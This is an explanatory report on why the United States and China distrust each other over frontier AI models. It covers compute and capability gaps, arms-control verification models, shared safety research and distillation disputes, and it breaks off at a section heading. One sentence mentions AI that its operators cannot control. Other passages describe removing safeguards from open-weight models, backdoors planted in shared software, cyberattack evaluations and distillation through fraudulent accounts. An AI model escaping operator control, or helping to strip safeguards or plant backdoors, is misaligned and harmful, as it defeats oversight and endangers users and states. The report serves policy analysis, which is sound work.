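# Frontier AI models and distrust between states: causes, affected countries and proposed governance

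## What frontier models are and which countries can build them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. As of early December 2026, companies in the United States and China build nearly all the models that come close to this level, and people in most other countries use those companies' models. Governments distrust each other over these models partly because of older rivalries and partly because of how developers build, store and sell them.

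### Basic terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data and adaptable to many tasks. GPT-4, for example, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, can draft letters, translate and write computer code. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Models do not stay at the frontier for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored about 159.

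Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model produces good answers. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, keeps the file and lets users reach the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Users of an open-weight model can run it without dealing with its developer. The American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

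A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards and pass it on, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026).

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself. AISI tests agents on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A complete attack on it requires 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. This is an example of an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

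Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, about 5.8 × 10²⁴. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, but marks that figure as speculative.

### How a frontier model differs from a narrow system

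A weather model produces a forecast from atmospheric measurements, and a medical-imaging model marks possible tumours on scans. Their developers know before training what each model will do and how to score it. A government that buys a foreign weather model can check its forecasts against the weather.

The same frontier model can answer a doctor's question, sort documents for an intelligence service and help a military unit plan a cyberattack. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) observes that many of the dangerous uses, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack or recruiting spies, also have military or intelligence value. He doubts that either the United States or China will give them up.

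Developers also cannot tell what a model will be able to do from its design, and find out only after training it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records that in two years the best models went from completing apprentice-level cyber tasks to completing some that normally require ten years' experience. The same general-purpose models had also overtaken PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology.

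Testing also gives only a partial answer. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on "The Last Ones". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, but completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five attempts would more likely than not have seen no successes.

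These properties give states four reasons to distrust each other. A government knows little about what a rival's model can do, because the developer keeps the weights and most of the test results. A competitor can copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs (distillation), or all of it by stealing the weights. The company that hosts a model, or that company's government, can withdraw it from foreign users. An agent that runs in one country can do damage on computers in another.

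### What it takes to build one

A developer needs chips, electricity, data, researchers and money. Chips are the tightest constraint at present.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Most of these chips go to American owners. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that draws on Epoch's data, puts the US share of frontier AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at less than 5%.

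Counts like these miss some of China's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* explains that its Chinese totals leave out chips smuggled past US export controls (legal restrictions on supplying technology abroad) and computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, but closing the gap with the US would take millions. Even with rentals included, the top US developers have roughly 16 times the compute of the top Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the think tank IFP reported in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). That ratio is higher than the national shares imply because it covers only the companies that train the leading models.

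China's own chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT offers 2 petaFLOPS (2,000 trillion operations a second) in low-precision arithmetic, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 offers 50 for running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The programming tools for Chinese chips are also unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

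China looks strongest in electricity, generating about twice as much as the United States. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that industry consumes almost two-thirds of China's power, and that cheap electricity cannot replace missing chips and memory, though it helps China run less efficient chips.

Qian finds no great Chinese advantage in data either. Developers in both countries begin training on much the same, mostly Western, internet; Chinese-language pages make up about 1.1% of the web. Post-training, the later stage, needs specialised material such as worked programming tasks, which Chinese developers still buy from outside suppliers. This stage has become far more important. Qian cites an estimate that it used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will use 55% by late 2026.

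The evidence on researchers is mixed. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and a growing share of them stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian counters that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. These findings can both be true, because Qian's figure covers only people who had already emigrated, while the 80,000 Hours figure includes new graduates. A change in where graduates work would take years to affect models.

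Building frontier models also takes a lot of money. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most of them give their best models away.

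A tenfold or sixteenfold shortage of compute does not produce an equally large gap in ability. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, about the same as Grok 4's 147 from half a year earlier. If the speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is roughly right, Kimi K2.5 used little more than a hundredth as much. Companies behind the leaders can use methods the leaders have already paid to discover, and can train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

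### How far apart American and Chinese models are

American companies have built every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

More recent estimates disagree, largely because they compare different things. Epoch AI measured general ability in May 2026 and only cyber skills in October, in a study listed under *Open-weight models*. AISI's July figure also covers only cyber skills. CAISI (2026) tested a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, across five fields. The GLM models in the table come from Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai.

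| Estimate | Models compared | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | Cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | General ability across many benchmarks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against closed models | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
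| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and leading closed models | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a lenient rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical re-runs of the data. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

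AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, but AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

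How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears to trail American models depends heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models about two months older. CAISI, which included tests that are not public, found it level with GPT-5, which is about eight months older. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%; on a private programming test, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that such tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since NIST, its parent agency, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. But it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and its eight-month estimate is close to Epoch's seven-month average.

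These differences also help explain why China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. When the best models all score near the top of a test, a lag of several months may amount to a few percentage points.

By late November the gap appeared to be widening. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese entry, scored 47. The site suggested that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightened its chip rules and American developers improved their defences against distillation. Part of the difference may come from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method that counted slightly against the Chinese models. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, for which ChinaTalk would add two months to the American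 lead.

### Europe and other developers

Some countries other than the United States and China have capable developers, but none at the frontier. The best known in Europe is Mistral AI, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. Its Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scored 121 on Epoch's index, lower than GPT-4, which was released 13 months earlier. Falcon-40B, released in 2023 by the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, scored 104. Both developers may have improved since those results, but no model from outside the United States has topped the index since then. Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models by country, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. Other states therefore depend on foreign suppliers for the strongest models.

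### What Washington and Beijing want from AI

The American and Chinese governments describe their aims differently. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of summer 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race". According to Werbach, the administration wants American models running on American hardware in as many countries as possible, both for the commercial advantage and for the control it would bring. Turbov writes in *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) that Washington judges leadership by computing scale, market value and the benchmark scores of frontier models, while Beijing judges it by how widely public services and industries use AI.

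China's "AI+" framework, which appeared shortly after the American plan, presents AI as an engine of economic development. It differs from that plan only in emphasis, because it also calls AI a new focus of international competition. Werbach quotes Xi Jinping urging the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in the field.

Chinese models also spread abroad because many of them are open-weight and cheap. El Financiero describes Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that uses agents to run other companies' routine work. Polsia moved most of that work to a model from MiniMax, in Shanghai, and its monthly AI bill fell from $1 million to $100,000.

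## Why rival states struggle to check each other's models or work on them together

If the American and Chinese governments each promised to hold back their most powerful models, each would want to know whether the other was keeping its word. Very little of the work is visible from outside, and a country that opened its data centres to inspectors could lose secrets it values more than the agreement. The same worry limits joint research, even research meant to make models safer.

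### What one government can learn about another's models

AI models are trained in data centres. A foreign government may find the building and estimate its electricity use, but it cannot tell from this which model the chips are training, or whether they are doing other work, such as answering customers' questions.

Once a developer releases a model, foreign governments can test it, but their tests show only the minimum it can do. The developer may have trained the public version to refuse dangerous requests, and may be keeping a stronger model to itself. Results also depend on the tester's skill. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best possible performance. Simply telling a model to "think step by step" significantly improved its results on many tasks.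 A government that does not know the best techniques will underestimate what a rival's model can do.

Checking the other country's models is probably harder for China than for the United States. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can examine them much more freely than Chinese testers can examine the strongest American models, which are hosted.

### Why a promise may not last

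A state may intend to keep a promise but have less reason to keep it after pulling ahead of its rivals. The rivals know this, so they may not believe the promise. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is what they call the power shift problem. A government that respects its rivals while they can hit back might behave differently once they cannot, so its present conduct is a poor guide to its future conduct. Another is the type shift problem, which is that a government's intentions may change, either because new leaders take office or because the prospect of dominance changes what the existing ones want.

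Governments often try to make a promise believable by ensuring that breaking it would hurt them, for instance by announcing it in public. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. An aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had an overwhelming lead, and then accept the damage to its reputation. Its own voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they might not get the chance once the other state was that far ahead.

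This is the hardest case, and it assumes that AI can give one country a decisive and lasting advantage over the others. Patell and Guest consider that speculative. To gain such an advantage, the leading country would have to, among other things, reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. The average American lead of seven months is far too small for that, although a small lead could compound.

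Rivals may also doubt that the United States would use such an advantage to destroy them. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent a conflict, and it would need to last only until they expected to catch up. But even a mistaken fear of destruction can be dangerous, because a government that believed its survival was at stake might attack first.

### Why inspections are hard to agree on

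Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspectors would see more than whether a state is complying. Such an agreement could save both sides money without making either weaker relative to the other. Its rarity is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, but a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

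In their model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. With slightly simplified notation, the first state will not cheat if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

Here c is the cost of one round of secret arming, and λ is the chance that it succeeds. G is how much better off the cheater would be after success than after punishment. S is the most the cheater could lose, which is all the value the deal creates for the two states together. τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ slightly discounts the next round because it comes later. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Better monitoring increases the expected loss, so enough of it makes cheating no longer worthwhile.

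Inspectors who check whether a state is arming also learn how strong its forces are and where its bases are vulnerable. The monitoring state could use this knowledge in an attack or an arms race. Once it had learned enough, it would gain more by doing so than by keeping the deal. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. But if deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

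Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as one of their cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A government that kept foreigners out of its AI laboratories for good security reasons could easily give the same impression.

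States can check limits on some weapons without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production and only intrusive inspections would have detected the switch.

Negotiators can also agree on inspections that reveal less. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place for its 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

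### A worked example

Suppose two states agree to hold back their most powerful models. On an illustrative scale, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races in secret while the other holds back gets 4, and the state it deceives gets 0. If inspectors detect the cheating, both states return to racing and get 1.

If inspectors detect cheating with probability d, a cheater gets 4 with probability 1 − d and 1 with probability d, which averages 4 − 3d. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3. It does at least as well as a cheater if 4 − 3d is at most 3, so d must be at least 1/3.

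Now suppose that each inspected state loses kd from leaked secrets, where k measures how much inspections reveal at a given level of detection. A state loses this amount whether or not it cheats, so the loss affects its decision to join but not its choice between cheating and complying. A state gets 3 − kd if it joins and 1 if it stays out, so joining is worthwhile only if d is at most 2/k.

| k | Lowest d that deters cheating | Highest d worth accepting | Workable range | Gain over racing at d = 1/3 |
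|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 only | 0 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/4 | None | −0.67 |

At k = 6, the agreement leaves both sides exactly as well off as racing would. Above 6, the burden of any inspections good enough to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's benefits.

The example treats a leak only as a loss to the inspected state. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a leak also strengthens the inspector, who may then break the deal, so the real range is probably narrower. The example also assumes that the two states are identical and that both can cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both can cheat. But a leading state has more secrets to lose than a follower and may expect to gain more from a race. An agreement has to suit whichever state has the narrower range.

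Inspectors in the example never raise a false alarm. If they did, a state might be punished even if it kept its word, so it would have less reason to do so.

The payoffs in the example may also be wrong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes an argument by Katzke and Futerman, and by Young, that a race to build AI far more capable than people is a "trust dilemma". They think such a race makes war and loss of control so likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. Secret racing could then be worth 2 instead of 4, and neither state would want to cheat a partner it trusted. Even with no inspections, each would hold back if it thought the other at least 50% likely to do the same. Inspectors would still be useful for reassuring each state that the other was holding back.

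### What makes frontier models costly to inspect

Inspectors would want to examine the machines that hold a model's weights, which would give them a chance to steal the model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could also learn about its security systems and weaknesses in its hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that current ways of checking AI development would need extensive openness, which could speed the transfer of technology between rivals. The leading country could therefore lose its lead by accepting checks meant to show that it was not trying to extend it.

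Vaynman and Volpe give a more general explanation in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes much else about the armed forces and the economy.

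Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states could accept intrusive inspections. Satellites had both problems by the late 1970s. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much. Almost every technology with both problems, including drones and cyber weapons, has remained outside arms control.

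In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe expected AI in general to join this group, and they called the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Frontier models fit the description well because they have both civilian and military uses. But they may be easier to monitor than other AI, because training one takes a very large number of scarce chips, so there are fewer places to watch.

Any scheme would also have to withstand serious efforts to defeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on cheating and on hiding it. Inspectors would then need more access to have the same chance of detecting cheating, which means a higher k in the worked example. Much work on verification aims to lower k, for example with devices that would confirm compliance and reveal little else.

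### Which safety research rivals could share

Rivals have worked together on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. American and Chinese scientists already write papers on AI safety together. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in the field.

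Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which such work could harm a country that takes part:

- It could advance the abilities of models generally, because some safety techniques also make models more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other things. A joint study of how attackers might use AI against a country's digital infrastructure, for example, could require details of that infrastructure.
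- It could give a partner the chance to do damage, such as by planting a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in shared software.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Research area | Advances models generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
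| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or an agreed outline for companies' safety plans. They suit cooperation between rival states because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards bodies to promote their own interests.

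Verification methods are well suited to joint work between rival states because they check specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used in training. The parties can agree beforehand which facts to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner could still build a backdoor into a verification method and later use it to fake compliance. To guard against this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

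Shared infrastructure, such as a jointly owned computing cluster, is risky because a partner can use it for almost anything. Some evaluations are also risky to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains specialist knowledge about such weapons, and the techniques used to elicit a model's full ability can also improve a rival's model. Tests for false or biased answers are much safer to share.

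These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese institution. The list of areas is not meant to be complete, and the paper does not compare the benefits of working in each. The paper rates research into verification, which is less sensitive than verification itself. Two countries could design an inspection method together and still refuse to let each other use it, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe.

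*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project to develop frontier models, led by the United States and its allies. It concludes that including an adversary would carry an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft.

### Whether frontier models draw more distrust than other AI

There are some reasons to think that states distrust frontier models more than any other kind of AI, including military systems. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argues that AI is so complex, opaque and fast-changing that governments find each other's intentions hard to verify. This applies particularly to general-purpose models. A government has a fair idea what a rival's AI-guided drone is for, but not what a rival's frontier model is for. Fears that one state will suddenly gain a decisive advantage also centre on very capable general systems.

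The comparison with military AI is much less clear. Vaynman and Volpe group drones and cyber weapons with AI as difficult cases. Governments may also know less about a rival's military systems than about its frontier models, because military systems usually have no public version to test.

Even a narrow AI system can cause alarm. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, could only play the board game Go. Yet a study quoted by Patell and Guest found that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Their suspicion seems to have depended more on who built the system than on what it could do.

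In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rivals can therefore agree on some military uses of AI, but a statement like this involves no inspections, so neither side had to trust the other with secrets.

The evidence on this question consists of historical comparisons, formal models, expert judgements and essays. It includes no surveys in which officials or the public compare frontier models with other kinds of AI. Most of it also concerns how hard agreements are to reach, which is related to distrust but distinct from it, since two allies might trust each other completely and still refuse to share weights for commercial reasons. It is probably harder to make checkable agreements about frontier models than about most civilian AI. It is unknown whether governments distrust each other's frontier models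 more than each other's military AI.

### Shared dangers as grounds for agreement

Some writers see frontier models as one of the few subjects on which rival states can agree. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds the same four fears in many countries: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control, which is the most disputed of the four.

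Governments are also choosing similar remedies, according to the article. South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP or more. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. Rules in California, New York and China require developers to report serious incidents.

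The article is an opinion piece that promotes a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, but the laws and frameworks it lists are evidence of common concerns. Most of them are domestic measures, however, so when a Chinese developer reports an incident to Beijing, Washington is not informed. Xiao agrees that the two countries share many of these fears but says this has rarely led to practical cooperation, because each government first asks whether a proposal would help the other side.

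Shared fears can still make an agreement easier. In the worked example, suppose both governments thought a race so dangerous that mutual racing was worth 0 instead of 1. Detected cheating would then leave the cheater with 0, so a detection probability of 1/4 would be enough to deter it. Each state would also accept a larger loss of secrets to avoid the race, so the highest workable k would double from 6 to 12. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that extreme shared risks have brought rival powers together before, but a state may still refuse to hold back if it cannot trust others to do the same.

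### Whether trust has to come first

Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the two countries also understand trust differently. She writes that in Western security policy, states can build trust gradually through rules and openness, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperation. Many in China would therefore see formal cooperation on a sensitive technology, at a time of deep distrust, as more dangerous than useful.

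The Western approach is familiar from the Cold War. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recalls Ronald Reagan's favourite Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and suggests that AI monitoring could follow the model of the American-Russian START treaties on nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that with enough monitoring neither side would need to trust the other.

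Xiao's account is only one scholar's view, and the historical record is less clear-cut. Britain opposed inspections between the wars because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. The United States backed away from its own proposal for unlimited missile inspections. Both countries were protecting secrets, which suggests that a government's attitude to inspection depends at least partly on what it has to hide.

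Xiao considers strategic trust between the two countries unrealistic for now, but she proposes limited technical cooperation that does not require it, such as exchanging information about AI failures and keeping communication lines open in a crisis. Bucknall and colleagues, who start from the risks of sharing research, also suggest common standards for reporting incidents.

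## Distillation, stolen weights and chip controls between the United States and China

A rival can obtain some or all of a frontier model's ability without repeating the work that produced it. In 2026 American agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale by training their own models on the answers of American ones. The US government also tightened its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent in other countries. The Chinese government rejects the accusations and calls them an attack on its AI industry.

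### Three ways to obtain a rival's model

A rival can obtain a complete model by stealing its weights or by downloading an open-weight model with its maker's permission. It can also distil a hosted model, but this does not give it the complete model.

| Route | What the rival obtains | What it still needs | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The complete model | Chips to run it | Illegal |
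| Distilling a hosted model | Answers to the questions it asks | A model of its own and chips to train it | Disputed, but often against the terms of service |
| Using open weights | The complete model | Chips to run it | Allowed, within the terms of the licence |

Theft of model weights could do the most damage to the leading country, because a single stolen file could wipe out its lead. According to CNN, Google's security researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers with many different motives were "increasingly targeting AI assets", including model weights. That month, American agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, not of stealing weights.

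### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation helps most in post-training, after the long and costly pretraining stage has given a model its basic abilities, as the analyst Kyle Chan explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

A Wall Street Journal guide in the Hindustan Times compares a newly pretrained model to a student who has read every mathematics textbook but never practised answering questions. Human experts can write example answers for it to learn from, but a stronger "teacher" model can produce them more cheaply. Engineers then use the teacher's answers and explanations to adjust the weights of the weaker "student" model.

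In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters describes the project in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse one expensive answer many times.

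Distillation cannot reproduce everything the teacher can do. The student learns from a sample of answers, so it may miss skills that the sample does not cover. It must also already be a capable model, which takes chips and a long pretraining run. Some developers also hide the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, so the student can learn only from the finished answers.

Even so, distillation may now save developers more than it once did, because post-training takes up a much larger share of their compute. The Shanghai researchers saw a danger in relying too much on distillation, because a developer that learns mainly from others' models has to wait for others to make breakthroughs.

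### The evidence of distillation

According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 of distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against three Chinese laboratories it competes with, including DeepSeek. It alleged that they had carried out more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 exchanges per account. If Anthropic identified the users correctly, these figures measure how heavily the laboratories used Claude, but not how much their own models improved as a result.

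In a joint advisory in September, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale". According to ITPro, the agencies said that Chinese developers had sent millions of queries to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since late 2024, and that some had used intermediaries to get around the American companies' restrictions. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

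The advisory also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Campaigns like these are good evidence that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but they do not show how good the companies' models would have been without it.

Anthropic reported further campaigns the same month. By then it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI as possible participants, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. The total is about 12 times the February figure, though part of the increase may come from better detection. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked some of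 the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

Reuters' review, published in November, relies much less on American companies' claims. Its reporters read more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller versions of its Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to produce plans for teams of agents working on programming problems.

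The review shows that many Chinese developers distil American models and openly describe doing so. It provides less evidence on the most serious American charge, that companies used fraudulent accounts to improve their flagship models. The papers The Straits Times describes mostly concern smaller models, and the Shanghai project used thousands of answers, not millions. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to supply factories with cheap AI, but do not direct companies to distil American models.

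### China's reply and the legal doubts

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and accused the United States of having "extensively distilled Chinese models".

American companies may well have distilled Chinese models. But most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and developers widely accept distilling such models. If the ministry meant those models, its countercharge would show that Americans also use the technique, but not that they evaded restrictions to do so.

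The accused companies have not directly denied distilling American models, according to the Hindustan Times. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, one of its executives said the model's performance came from fundamental innovations, not distillation. This does not rule out that Moonshot distilled American models.

Some legal specialists doubt that distilling a hosted model is theft. They think a model's answers are unlikely to count as intellectual property, as books and films do. Even if the answers did count, a distiller learns from them without copying them directly, much as a new writer learns from reading.

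American companies have a better case in contract law. Anthropic's terms of service bar Chinese companies from using Claude, and OpenAI's restrict using its models' output to build competing models. A company could sue for breach and argue that the distiller had cost it sales. But it would have to prove who was behind the accounts, which is hard when the distiller works through middlemen abroad. The case might also take years, and by then both companies would have replaced the models concerned.

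### How much distillation has helped China

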